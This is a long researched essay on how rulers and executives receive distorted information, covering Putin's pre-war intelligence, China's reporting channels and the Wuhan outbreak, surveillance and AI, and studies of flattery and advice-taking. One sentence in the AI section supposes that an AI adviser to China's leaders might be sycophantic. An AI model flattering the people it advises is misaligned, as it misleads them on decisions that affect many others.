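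Isolation may have hardened Putin's opinions about Ukraine, but it didn't create them. In 2008 the Russian press reported that he had told President George W. Bush that Ukraine was not even a real country. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Like Saddam's belief that Americans were cowardly, this view of Ukraine was his own, and an adviser could please him by confirming it.

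### What the spies told the Kremlin

The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, also ran much of Russia's spying in Ukraine, through a branch called the Fifth Service. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that the FSB had told the Kremlin to expect a quick collapse, and that some of its officers had been choosing flats in Kyiv. According to the Post, polls done for the FSB suggested that many Ukrainians would resist, but the agency kept sending optimistic assessments. Golikov's reports to Stalin similarly combined accurate facts with a comforting conclusion. It is unclear whether Putin saw the polls. The Post relied largely on Ukrainian and Western security officials, who had access to intercepted messages but also an interest in making the FSB look foolish.

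Russia's behaviour is stronger evidence that somebody expected an easy victory. Riot police travelled with the columns advancing on Kyiv. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, reported in late 2022 that Russia had planned to finish the invasion in ten days and be ready to annex Ukraine by August. A Ukrainian general co-wrote the report, but the use of riot police supports the same conclusion. It doesn't show whether the FSB persuaded Putin that Ukraine would fall or wrote what it knew he believed.

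Putin's expectation that Kyiv would fall quickly is also not strong evidence of flattery, because American officials, who had no reason to please him, expected the same. Scott Berrier, the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told the Senate in March 2022 that he had been wrong to doubt the Ukrainians' will to fight. If free and well-funded analysts could misjudge Ukraine, frightened Russian analysts could have made an honest mistake too.

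In March 2022 Russian exiles reported that Putin had put Sergei Beseda, the head of the Fifth Service, under house arrest for his bad intelligence. Some later said he was in prison. In March 2025 Beseda appeared in Riyadh as one of Russia's negotiators with the United States. The simplest explanation is that the story was false or exaggerated, though Putin may have forgiven him. When President Biden mentioned such reports in 2022, he cautioned that there wasn't much hard evidence.

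On 30 March 2022 the White House communications director, Kate Bedingfield, said that Putin's advisers were misinforming him about how badly the army was doing and how much sanctions were hurting, because they were too afraid to tell him the truth. Her claim concerned what Putin heard after the war had started, so it does not explain the invasion, though people often cite it as an explanation. The Kremlin replied that the Americans did not understand how it made decisions. The United States did not publish its evidence. It had correctly warned in public that Russia would invade, which is a reason to take its claim seriously, but it also stood to gain if Putin began to distrust his generals.

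### The doubts that reached Putin

The rival account is that Putin heard objections and overrode them. Some warnings certainly reached him. Burns travelled to Moscow in November 2021 and told him by telephone what Western countries would do if he invaded. Weeks before the war, two retired officers published warnings in Russia under their own names. General Leonid Ivashov wrote an open letter against the war, and Colonel Mikhail Khodaryonok wrote in a Moscow newspaper that Ukrainians would fight and that nobody would greet Russian troops with flowers. Putin may not have read them, but his staff almost certainly knew of them.

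It is harder to establish what Putin's own officials told him. The Financial Times reported that the head of the central bank, Elvira Nabiullina, and the head of the largest state bank, Herman Gref, warned him about sanctions a month before the invasion. Reuters reported in September 2022, citing three sources close to the leadership, that his envoy on Ukraine, Dmitry Kozak, told him around the start of the war that he had a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and that Putin turned it down. The Kremlin called the report untrue. Kozak stayed in office until September 2025, which suggests that Putin did not ruin every official who brought him unwelcome news.

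People who were near a failed decision have reason to say that they opposed it. Suppose two of a ruler's ten advisers warned him before a disastrous war. If both say so afterwards, and half of the other eight falsely say the same, only two of the six claims will be true. Such a claim needs support from something written before the war, or from a witness who gains nothing by supporting it.

Egorov and Sonin's theory of "degenerate autocracy" traces the invasion to a ruler surrounded by incompetent loyalists. It explains why Putin's advice might have been poor, but it isn't evidence of what he was told. The rival accounts can both be true because they concern different facts. Putin could have believed the FSB about Ukraine's weakness while hearing plainly from his bankers what sanctions would cost, and decided that a short war was worth the economic damage.

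### Judging evidence about a closed court

A regime's own records have a great advantage over outside inference because the people in them did not know how events would turn out. When Saddam's colleague asked "so what?" about an American attack, he was not trying to look wise to an interrogator. Interviews with prisoners and leaks from anonymous officials come from people who do know the outcome. But recordings capture only what people said in the room. A minister's silence on tape could mean fear, agreement or ignorance, and only an interview might reveal which.

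| Claim | Confidence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Saddam's colleagues debated how to take Kuwait more than whether America would fight | Fairly high | Tapes from before and after the invasion, though other meetings are missing |
| Saddam killed his health minister for telling him to step down | Low | One late interview, and relatives disagree |
| Officers hid the army's weakness from Saddam before 2003 | High | Many interviews agree, though the best scenes depend on Hamdani |
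| Better reports would have saved Saddam | Low | His main error was his own theory about America |
| Putin expected a short war | High | How Russia planned and equipped the invasion |
| The FSB encouraged him to expect one | Medium | Leaks from hostile governments, consistent with his plans |
| Advisers misled Putin about the fighting in March 2022 | Medium | A government with good intelligence and a motive, but no published proof |
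| Putin heard serious doubts before he invaded | High for foreign warnings, medium for Russian officials | Burns's visit is certain, but the private conversations come from unnamed sources |

Even recordings need checking when a government chose to release them. After Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan in 1995, Iraqi television released a recording in which he appeared to call for the invasion of Kuwait, and he said that the government had doctored it. The Kremlin also chose to show its film of the Security Council meeting, so the film is a poor guide to what Putin's advisers told him off camera.

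## How China's government has tried to get honest reports since Mao

China's leaders have relied more on institutions than Saddam Hussein, who tried to bypass his frightened officials by going to the front and questioning soldiers himself. Since Mao died in 1976, the Communist Party has kept the secret news bulletins of his day, taken petitions, opened telephone hotlines, sent out inspectors, set its officials numerical targets and let journalists criticise some officials.

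Dimitrov (2023), in *Dictatorship and Information*, used archives from China, Bulgaria and elsewhere to argue that institutions like these can solve the dictator's dilemma. Communist dictatorships have outlasted every other kind and have had relatively few coups, which suggests to him that their leaders usually found out what people thought. Egorov and Sonin, by contrast, think that dictators' ministries, committees and intelligence services are often set up in ways that stop them from passing information on. China is a good place to test the two views because its government probably collects more information about its people than any dictatorship ever has, according to Wallace (2023) in *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*.

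### Secret news for the leaders

Journalists at Xinhua, the state news agency, write stories that editors send either to the newspapers or to a classified bulletin, as Dimitrov describes in *Eyes Only*. The best-known bulletin, *Neibu cankao* (Internal Reference), originally went only to members of the Central Committee and of the provinces' standing committees. Dimitrov analysed all 3,612 issues from September 1949 to December 1964. The issues reported famine, shortages, theft by officials and, most often, hostile opinions of the Party, while the *People's Daily* was printing praise.

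The bulletins avoid two of the problems rulers face. A Xinhua reporter isn't responsible for a county's harvest, so he has less reason than the county's party secretary to exaggerate it. And because few people read the bulletins, discontented people don't learn from them how many others share their opinion.

Leaders valued the bulletins, and Mao and Zhou Enlai insisted on reading some of them before bed. The bulletins kept appearing throughout the Great Leap Forward but did not prevent the famine.

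Dimitrov thinks that today's leaders do pay attention, because they often write instructions on the reports, turning them into policy documents. They did this to 1,460 Xinhua reports in 2005, about four a day, and to 4,557 in 2011, about twelve a day. These figures show that leaders read the reports, but not whether the reports were true or what share leaders ignored. The practice may also encourage a new kind of distortion, because a writer who hopes for a leader's response has a reason to choose subjects that already interest the leader. Chinese academics told Dimitrov that an internal report can earn them a bigger bonus and a faster promotion than a journal article.

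Secret bulletins can also help people who are plotting against the ruler. In 1989 Todor Zhivkov, who had ruled Bulgaria for 35 years, knew about both the public's discontent and a plot against him, but he still lost power. Matovski (2024), reviewing Dimitrov's book, notes that the plotters dared to act only after reading the security services' reports of growing discontent.

### Petitions and hotlines

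Chinese citizens can take complaints to "letters and visits" offices at every level of government. In CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), an interview about his book, Dimitrov says he was surprised that Communist officials wanted more complaints. They did because people complain to a government they expect to help them. When complaints dropped in one Bulgarian region, an administrator remarked that either the government had solved everyone's problems or people no longer trusted it. Xi Jinping's father, also a senior official, reasoned similarly. Complaints fell in both China and eastern Europe before the upheavals of 1989.

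A complaint is also safer for the government than a protest, because other people can't see it and join in. Most complaints are about jobs, housing or land, and the people who complain are not a random sample, but officials can count the complaints and look for trends. Rulers trusted complaints more than opinion polls. A Bulgarian pollster recalled telling the leadership that 90–92% support for official policy could not be true, and said the leaders already knew this.

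Complaints are useful only if local officials let them through. For years Beijing ranked local governments by how many of their residents came to the capital to petition, with fewer petitioners earning a better rank. Officials could improve their ranking by solving people's problems, but it was often easier to have the petitioners caught. Human Rights Watch reported in 2009 that local governments were holding some of them in unofficial "black jails" in Beijing. A low count could therefore mean either that residents were content or that officials were seizing petitioners. The government dropped the ranking in 2013. The Chinese scholar Yu Jianrong found in 2004 that only about 0.2% of the petitioners he studied had got their problem solved.

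Telephone hotlines suffer less from this, because callers don't have to travel past the officials they are complaining about. Chinese cities now share the number 12345. Since 2019 Beijing has ranked its more than 300 subdistricts and townships on how often they respond to callers, solve their problems and satisfy them. This works well for broken heating, because callers know whether it is still broken and aren't afraid to say so. But the ranking also gives local officials a reason to plead with callers or pressure them. Few people would also call a government hotline to object to a national policy.

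### Counting a few things

After Mao, the Party's leaders deliberately watched only a few numbers, an approach Wallace calls "limited, quantified vision". Local officials competed for promotion by raising output, tax revenue and investment, and Beijing did not look closely at how they did it. A growth target should remove the temptation Prendergast's worker faces, because an official no longer has to guess what his superior thinks.

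The arrangement worked well for about two decades. Hundreds of millions of people became better off, and the targets probably helped the Party to promote able officials. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites one study which found that the Party avoided the trade-off between loyalty and competence by rotating and promoting officials, and another which found that nepotism still mattered a great deal at the top. Meanwhile corruption, pollution and debt grew, because promotion didn't depend on limiting them.

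Officials also faked economic figures, which they collected themselves. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party secretary of Liaoning province and later prime minister, told the American ambassador that local output figures were "man-made". He said he preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. Ten years later, Liaoning's governor admitted that the province had inflated its revenue figures from 2011 to 2014.

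The economist Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, measured this kind of exaggeration around the world. He compared countries' reported growth from 1992 to 2013 with the growth in their lights at night, which satellites record and no statistics office can alter. Lights tend to increase with economic output everywhere, but the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in a dictatorship than in a democracy. Martínez concluded that dictatorships overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%. A dictatorship whose economy grew by 4% a year might report 5.4%, and after twenty years it would claim that its economy had grown to 2.9 times its original size instead of 2.2.

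The gap remained after Martínez adjusted for many ways in which dictatorships' economies might differ, such as having more factories or fewer street lamps. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. Very poor countries can get cheap loans from the World Bank, so their dictators gain by making the country look poor, and the exaggeration appeared only once countries had become too rich to qualify.

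His figure is an average across many countries, and researchers disagree about China. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song, 2019) used tax records to check official output. The national statistics bureau knows that provinces pad their figures and marks them down by about 5% of GDP on average. The paper found that this discount was about right until 2007. After 2008 the padding grew but the discount did not, so the national figures overstated growth by nearly two percentage points a year. Other economists, using satellite images of night lights, have concluded that China's growth may have been understated.

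The government has responded in part by measuring more things. Cities now have dozens of air-quality stations, and factories have live monitors on their filters. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into an air monitor so that it would record cleaner air.

### Sending inspectors

Xi Jinping, who became the Party's leader in November 2012, has also sent people to carry out inspections. Wallace describes Xi's visit to Hebei province in 2013, when officials confessed their faults to him over two days of meetings. Some were close to tears, and state television broadcast the scenes. The officials based their confessions on thousands of complaints from the public. Hebei's party secretary, Zhou Benshun, admitted to carelessness, laziness and caring more about growth than about people's interests.

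Zhou confessed to a fault that his new superior was already criticising and that thousands of other officials shared, but not to taking bribes. He was like Plutarch's flatterer who scolds his patron about the furniture, except that Zhou scolded himself. The Party put him under investigation two years later, and in 2017 a court jailed him for fifteen years.

Inspections have still uncovered a lot. By 2017 the Party's central teams had visited all 277 of the provincial governments, ministries, state companies and other bodies on their list, and had helped to bring down many senior officials. The teams can interview staff in private and take secret denunciations, so honest subordinates can report problems without going through their bosses. But inspectors who come to look for corruption hear mostly about corruption, and people may denounce rivals as well as corrupt officials. Wallace adds that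 officials who fear inspectors may try to avoid mistakes by doing as little as possible.

### Letting journalists criticise local officials

Rulers can also use newspapers to check on officials. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, explain why only some dictators do. A free press shows the dictator which officials are failing, but it also shows his subjects how badly he governs, and they may overthrow him. A dictator without oil depends on taxes, so he needs officials who run the economy well, while one with plenty of oil can tolerate bad officials and loses more if he is overthrown.

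Suppose that good officials would produce 100 in taxes and bad ones 70, and that a free press would ensure good officials but carry a 10% risk of a revolution in which the dictator loses everything. With no oil, he can expect 90 with a free press and 70 without, so he allows one. With 400 in oil money, he can expect 450 with a free press and 470 without, so he censors. In this example, he censors once his oil is worth more than 200. The evidence broadly fits the model. As Egorov and Sonin summarise it, dictatorships with more oil have less press freedom, but democracies show no such effect.

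This model compares countries by how free their press is, but China allows criticism of some people and not others. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, argued that a government can get most of the benefit of a free press by allowing reporting on low-level officials and adjusting how much it allows. An early draft, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009), has a simple version of the model. Local officials may be corrupt, which makes their districts more likely to do badly. Newspapers report on districts that are doing badly, up to a limit, and the government punishes the officials they name. People in unhappy districts read the papers, estimate how many others are unhappy, and decide whether to revolt.

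In an example with invented numbers, a country has 1,000 counties, and its censors allow 100 exposés a year. Bad years are four times as common as terrible ones. A revolt's chance of success equals the share of counties that are unhappy, and unhappy counties revolt if they think this chance is above 40%.

| Year | Unhappy counties | Exposés printed | Unhappy counties exposed | Revolt's real chance | Chance as unhappy readers see it |
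|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | 50 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Bad | 150 | 100 | 67% | 15% | 38% |
| Terrible | 600 | 100 | 17% | 60% | 38% |

Readers who see 100 exposés know that the year is either bad or terrible, but can't tell which. Bad years are more common, but an unhappy reader also knows that his own county is in trouble, which is four times as likely in a terrible year. He therefore thinks the two are equally likely, puts a revolt's chances halfway between 15% and 60%, and stays at home. If the censors allowed 200 exposés, the papers would print 150 in a bad year and 200 in a terrible one, so readers would know when a year was terrible.

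In Lorentzen's model, the censorship that protects the government also hides discontent from it. The government learns the least in the terrible year, when it most needs to know. It misses five out of six unhappy counties that year and doesn't know how many it has missed.

China's censors behave much as the model predicts. The rule for journalists was "swat flies but don't beat tigers", meaning they could attack minor officials but not powerful ones. In 2007 a television journalist revealed that brick kilns in Shanxi province had enslaved as many as a thousand people, some of them children. The Central Propaganda Department let reporters pursue the story for a time, then stopped them. An editor told Lorentzen that when coverage goes on for long, articles tend to move from the facts to their causes. But provincial censors undermine this system because, to protect their careers, they try to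 suppress local scandals that Beijing might want to hear about.

Dimitrov doubts that the government needs newspapers for information, since it has its own internal bulletins. He thinks public exposés mainly make it look responsive. In July 2024 the *Beijing News* reported that tanker lorries were carrying liquid fuel made from coal and then cooking oil, without being cleaned in between. The paper called this an open secret. Police arrested two drivers, and the government drafted new rules. Dimitrov strongly suspects that an internal bulletin had reported the practice months or years earlier, but he cannot check this until somebody releases the documents. *Legitimacy on Air*, an essay on Chinese local television, similarly treats programmes that expose slow services and bad roads as "controlled criticism" that makes the state look responsive and capable.

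If Dimitrov is right, the government knows more than it does in Lorentzen's model, because Xinhua can put in its secret bulletins what the censors keep out of the newspapers. But a leader can ignore a secret report about lorries more easily than a published one that millions of people have read. Lorentzen also predicts that the press may lose freedom as the internet spreads news that the government can't control.

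### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

In 2002 and 2003 Chinese officials hid cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, for months. The government then built a computer system so that hospitals could report dangerous infections directly to the national disease control centre in Beijing, bypassing the local officials who had hidden the outbreak.

In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with an unexplained pneumonia, later named COVID-19. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the national reporting system. Beijing's health authorities learned of the outbreak only after somebody leaked two of Wuhan's internal notices on 30 December.

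That day Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, warned his former classmates in a private online chat. On 3 January the police made him sign a statement admitting that he had spread false rumours. The hospital severely reprimanded Ai Fen, who ran its emergency department and had passed on the laboratory report that his warning was based on. National television had already announced that police had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, so doctors all over China could see that they might be punished for similar warnings.

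Wuhan's officials also distorted the figures by defining a case narrowly. For a time they generally counted a patient only if he had some link to the seafood market where the outbreak seemed to have begun. This excluded people who had caught the disease from relatives, so the disease did not appear from the figures to be spreading between people.

The Associated Press reported in April 2020 that the national centre registered no new cases from local officials between 5 and 17 January. The city and then the province held their annual political meetings during most of that time. The official total was 41 on 11 January, though the national centre later counted 757 confirmed patients who had fallen ill by 10 January. Delay explains part of this gap, because people see a doctor some days after they fall ill and there were few tests at first, but it can't explain nearly two weeks without a new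 case.

Inspectors didn't do much better. Beijing sent a team of experts to Wuhan on 31 December and another on 8 January, and a member of the second later told Chinese reporters that local officials had hidden infections among medical staff. The third team included Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS. On 20 January he said on television that people were catching the new coronavirus from one another and that one patient had infected 14 medical workers. The government locked down the city three days later.

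Local concealment explains only part of the delay. The Associated Press obtained notes of a teleconference on 14 January at which the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. The public heard no similar warning for six days, and the AP estimated that more than 3,000 people were infected in that time. Xi later said that he had given instructions about the outbreak on 7 January. Wuhan's mayor complained on television that he could not release information without permission. Beijing was therefore badly informed for the first two weeks of January, partly because its own officials were afraid, but it knew enough to warn the public six days before it did.

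Some of the channels did help. The leaked notices brought experts to Wuhan within a day, and the government took about three weeks to admit that the disease was spreading between people, whereas it had taken months to admit how bad SARS was. Doctors also didn't know at first how the new virus spread. After the lockdown, Chinese magazines investigated the cover-up boldly for several weeks before the censors tightened control again, which fits Lorentzen's model. But most of the important information came from people who broke the rules, such as whoever leaked the notices. The channels the government had built to get honest reports still ran through people who were afraid of their superiors.

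### Whether machines can replace honest speech

Some researchers think computers can make up for this fear. A ruler with enough cameras, phone records and payment data might not need frank speech, because he could see what people do. Xu Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, found that Chinese counties with digital surveillance systems arrested more political activists. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. People also inform the government without meaning to. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, examined 13.2 billion social media posts from 2009 to 2013 and found that they helped to predict protests and which officials would later face corruption charges.

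These studies show that surveillance helps a government find and stop its opponents, but not that it helps the government learn about its own mistakes. Xu found that counties with surveillance also spent less on public services, perhaps because they could now arrest a few people instead of trying to please everyone. In Dimitrov's terms, these governments went back to finding people to punish instead of making concessions.

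Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that machine learning may make dictators' ignorance worse. A program learns from records, and in a dictatorship those records leave out what people were afraid to say and include what officials thought would please their superiors. The program's conclusions shape policy, the policy affects what people dare to say, and their words become new records. Democracies have similar problems with biased data, but their journalists, courts and voters can expose a program's mistakes, while a dictator has silenced most of the people who might do so.

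Suppose that 300 people in a town are angry, and one in five of them complains online. A program trained on this pattern multiplies the 60 complaints by five and correctly estimates that 300 people are angry. The police then arrest some of those who complained, and now only one in twenty dares to post. The program still multiplies by five, so its estimate from 15 complaints is 75 angry people. The mayor concludes that the arrests worked, though all 300 are still angry. A bigger computer would make the same mistake, because its data would also lack the complaints that people were afraid to post.

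Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts had tested part of this argument in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They trained one language program on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on the Chinese version of Wikipedia, which the government blocks. The programs learned different associations for words such as "democracy", which affected how software built on them judged the tone of news headlines. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Yang and Roberts warned that data from dictatorships can also affect AI systems that people use in democracies.

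The strongest real example comes from Xinjiang, a region in western China where the government has detained hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other minorities. According to police documents that journalists published in 2019, a computer platform there flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training". Human Rights Watch found that the platform's warning signs included using too much electricity and avoiding one's neighbours. The government had almost no way to learn how often the platform was wrong, because a flagged person could not safely dispute the result and an official who let him go would take the blame if he later caused trouble.

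The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about censorship. In March 2025 the technology site TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples that somebody was using to train a language model to recognise sensitive writing in Chinese. They included complaints about police extorting money from businesses and about rural poverty, subjects that would have fitted in *Neibu cankao*. Such a model could help censors delete complaints or help editors collect them for a bulletin. The leak did not reveal who had built the model.

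Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026) that Chinese chatbots refused more political questions than foreign ones and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Companies train public chatbots to avoid such subjects, so this does not show that China's leaders get bad advice. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity used about 40,000 examples to retrain a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek to discuss subjects banned in China. A government that wanted a frank AI adviser could presumably do the same, though the adviser might still be sycophantic. Outsiders don't know what AI systems tell China's senior leaders.

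So the argument about censored data is strongest for facts that nobody dares to write down, and weakest for those that people reveal by accident. In Wuhan, a program that read every official case report from the second week of January 2020 would have found no new cases. But researchers later found that searches for "SARS" and for symptoms such as shortness of breath had risen on WeChat, China's main messaging service, in December 2019, before the government announced the outbreak. Such a rise is much easier to spot afterwards than at the time, and someone would still have had to tell the city's party secretary about it.

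## Chief executives and experimental subjects given power

The doctors who warned of Wuhan's outbreak risked a police reprimand, and Stalin's spy chiefs risked their lives. A manager in an American company risks losing a promotion or, at worst, his job, and he can look for another one. If managers flatter chief executives anyway, then depending on someone powerful is enough to make people flatter him, even without terror. Volunteers in a laboratory hardly depend on one another, so experiments can show what people do with bad news and advice when nobody can punish them.

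### Flattery among American executives

In Henretty's *Mirror, mirror* (2012), the management professor Ithai Stern recalls that he became interested in flattery in the early 2000s, after Enron, an American energy company that had hidden its debts, collapsed and people were asking where the company boards had been.

In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) tried to measure how flattery affects the person who receives it. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies, picked at random from those with sales above $100 million, and 572 replied. The researchers dropped executives who left within three years or about whom too few directors answered later questions, which left 451. They also wrote to 7,683 managers and directors who dealt with these executives and might have flattered them, and 3,135 answered.

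In the questionnaire, the researchers asked these people how often in the past year they had complimented the chief executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his insight on a strategic issue, and how often they had agreed with him without fully sharing his view. On average they admitted to doing each between three and four times. One manager told the researchers that he had praised a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period but had not mentioned that the whole industry had been recovering.

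Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by asking each chief executive to compare his own strategic judgement and leadership with those of his peers, and subtracting the average rating that the others gave him. The more flattery an executive received, the more he overrated himself. Executives who overrated themselves were less likely to change a failing strategy over the next two years, judging by their companies' spending on things such as advertising, research and equipment. Companies that changed less tended to go on doing badly. Among executives of struggling companies, one who received a standard deviation more flattery than average was 64% more likely to eventually lose his job. If 10 in 100 would otherwise have lost their jobs, about 16 would.

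The links are real but modest. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was 0.24, so flattery alone is associated with only about 6% of the variation in overconfidence between executives. A survey also can't rule out that vain executives attract flatterers. The pattern held, though, when Park and colleagues repeated the analysis for 313 executives whose earlier overconfidence they knew, and again when they adjusted for a measure of narcissism.

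Most of the flattery came from managers and directors at other companies. The chief executive could not dismiss them, but he could recommend them for a seat on a board, and those of lower standing flattered him most. So the prospect of a future favour can be enough to make people flatter someone they neither fear nor work for.

The flattered executives did not hear less bad news. Park and colleagues asked both sides how often people had told the chief executive about poor results, new competitors or critics of his strategy, and found no significant relation between the answers and how much flattery he received. The flattered executives had the same facts as others but more faith in their own judgement. Plutarch thought that flatterers corrupt the standard by which a ruler judges himself, and something similar seems to have happened to these executives. But counting items of bad news doesn't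 distinguish a mild remark from a grave warning, so it would not show whether managers had softened their warnings.

### Keeping quiet about bad news

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser studied softening and omission directly in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). They let students learn that somebody had telephoned with good or bad news from home for another participant, who had not yet arrived. When he came in, the students were more likely to pass on the full message if the news was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

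The students had not caused the bad news, and the man they kept it from was a stranger with no power over them. People are therefore somewhat reluctant to bring bad news even when no ruler has given them a reason to be.

People's reluctance to give bad news may come largely from embarrassment. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson (1987) asked volunteers to tell someone how he had done on a test. Volunteers he could see took about twice as long to start reporting a failure as a success, but those he could not see took about the same time for both. A ruler might therefore learn more from written reports than from face-to-face meetings, as long as his officials fear nothing worse than embarrassment.

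### Hearing advice and ignoring it

The other half of the problem is how powerful people respond to the truth when they hear it. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies of this, two of them experiments.

In the larger experiment, 254 adults recruited online looked at photographs of three jars of coins and guessed how much money was in each. Some then spent about two minutes writing about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and some about their recent meals. Everyone then saw another person's guesses and could change their own. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the other guess, with 0% meaning they ignored it and 100% meaning they adopted it.

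People who had written about having power moved 19% of the way from their first guess to their adviser's, compared with 28% for those who had written about lacking power and 26% for those who had written about meals. If someone first guessed that a jar held $20 and the adviser said $30, these averages would give a final guess of $21.90 for the powerful group and $22.80 for the powerless group. The powerful group was also more confident, though its first guesses were no better. The adviser was always right to the nearest dollar, so all three groups gave the advice too little weight, and power made this somewhat worse.

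The other experiment tested whether this made people less accurate. The researchers had 126 students estimate tuition fees at seven American universities, and gave them the guesses of earlier students, some good and some poor. The high-power group moved 19% of the way towards this advice and the low-power group 25%. The high-power group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average, against $8,748 for the low-power group. A gap at least that large would turn up about 9% of the time even if power made no difference. There is clearer evidence that the high-power group made too little use of the advice, since averaging their own guess with the adviser's each time would have cut their error by $1,542, compared with only $498 for the low-power group.

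The evidence from real workplaces is weaker. See and colleagues asked 208 people about to start a business degree how much power they had at work, and asked their coworkers how well these people took advice. The simple correlation was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Power was related to taking advice only after the researchers adjusted for sex, how long the coworkers had worked together, and how good a leader each person seemed. In the remaining study, of 63 students, those who felt more powerful in general took less advice, but the researchers did not give anyone power.

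*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports four experiments on how feeling powerful affects people's use of advice, including advice from experts. In the first, 107 students guessed people's weights from photographs, then wrote about having power, lacking it, or a trip to the supermarket, and then guessed again with advice. As in the coin study, students who felt more powerful took less advice. The later experiments varied how experienced or accurate the adviser was. People who felt weak or neutral gave an expert's advice more weight than a beginner's, but people who felt powerful discounted both equally.

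Tost and colleagues found that this was partly because the powerful felt they were competing with the expert. When led to feel cooperative instead, the powerful gave the expert's advice more weight than the beginner's. Unlike the dictator in Egorov and Sonin's model, who avoids able viziers, these students were in no danger of being overthrown, yet they still treated an expert as a rival.

Power may also make it harder to notice what other people are thinking. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006), in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, asked students to write about having or lacking power and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had written about having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anybody facing them. In other experiments, powerful participants were more likely to assume that others knew what they knew, and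 were worse at recognising people's emotions from their expressions. The difficulty with expressions would matter to a ruler, because an official may show on his face what he leaves out of his report.

These experiments test only how listeners behave, because the advisers had no reason to flatter or hide anything, while Rosen and Tesser's tests only how speakers behave. At a real court both happen together. A chief executive might think a factory will cost $100 million while his engineers privately think it will cost $200 million.

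| What the engineers tell him | His estimate if he gives their figure half the weight | His estimate if he gives it a fifth of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million, the truth | $150 million | $120 million |
| $160 million, softened | $130 million | $112 million |

If his engineers are timid and he listens badly, his estimate is $112 million. Braver engineers would raise it by only $8 million, while better listening would raise it by $18 million. A ruler who protects dissenters, as Machiavelli advised, gains little from them unless he also gives their opinions more weight.

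### Which findings have held up

The reluctance to pass on bad news is the most reliable of these results, because other psychologists have also found it with different kinds of news. In Bond and Anderson's study, though, it appeared only when the recipient could see the messenger.

Galinsky's findings on perspective have fared worse. In *Many Labs 3* (2016), Charles Ebersole and colleagues tried to replicate ten published findings with about 3,000 people, most of them students at some twenty universities. They repeated Galinsky's experiment on whether power makes people forget that others lack their knowledge, and found essentially no effect. They did not repeat the forehead test.

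The advice experiments fall somewhere in between. Tost and colleagues reached the same basic result as See and colleagues with a different task, but the two teams were not fully independent. Richard Larrick, a member of Tost's team, had commented on the See paper and helped See's team reach the business students it surveyed. Both teams also created a feeling of power by asking people to recall a time when they had it. Lammers and colleagues, who studied when this method changes behaviour, suggest that it depends on how easily the memory comes to mind, so a student who struggles to think of an example may not feel powerful. The Tost paper also calls for caution because a Harvard inquiry concluded in 2023 that Francesca Gino, another member of the team, had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies.

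No independent team appears to have repeated the study of chief executives, and few could persuade 450 of them to answer such questions.

### How a firm corrects its chief executive

A chief executive who listens badly can still find out that he is wrong, because many people who affect his company do not need his favour.

An investor who thinks a company is badly run can sell its shares, or bet against them, without telling anyone, and he makes money only if he is right. Flattery therefore can't easily hide a falling share price, but the price doesn't show why it fell. Park and colleagues argue that an overconfident executive will blame the industry, the economy or the subordinates who carried out his plan.

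Rivals correct a chief executive without trying to, because customers buy a better product whatever his managers say about his judgement. The board of directors can go further and dismiss him, but directors are a less reliable check than investors, since they were among the people who admitted to flattery.

Employees can resign or talk to outsiders. A company that loses its best engineers has been warned, even if they leave politely. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes research by Gareth Keeves, James Westphal and Michael McDonald, who found that managers who flatter their chief executive quickly come to resent him. The Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned* adds that these managers were more likely to admit criticising him to journalists. Xenophon's Hiero suspected similar disloyalty in the people who made the greatest show of loving him. In a company this disloyalty can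 be useful, because investors may read in a newspaper what a flatterer kept from his boss.

These checks can be slow. Enron's share price was high in 2000 partly because its accounts were false. In August 2001 a vice president, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, in writing that accounting scandals might destroy the company. Lay had the company's outside lawyers look into her warning, and they advised that no wider investigation was needed. By then some investors had been betting against the shares for months. Enron went bankrupt in December.

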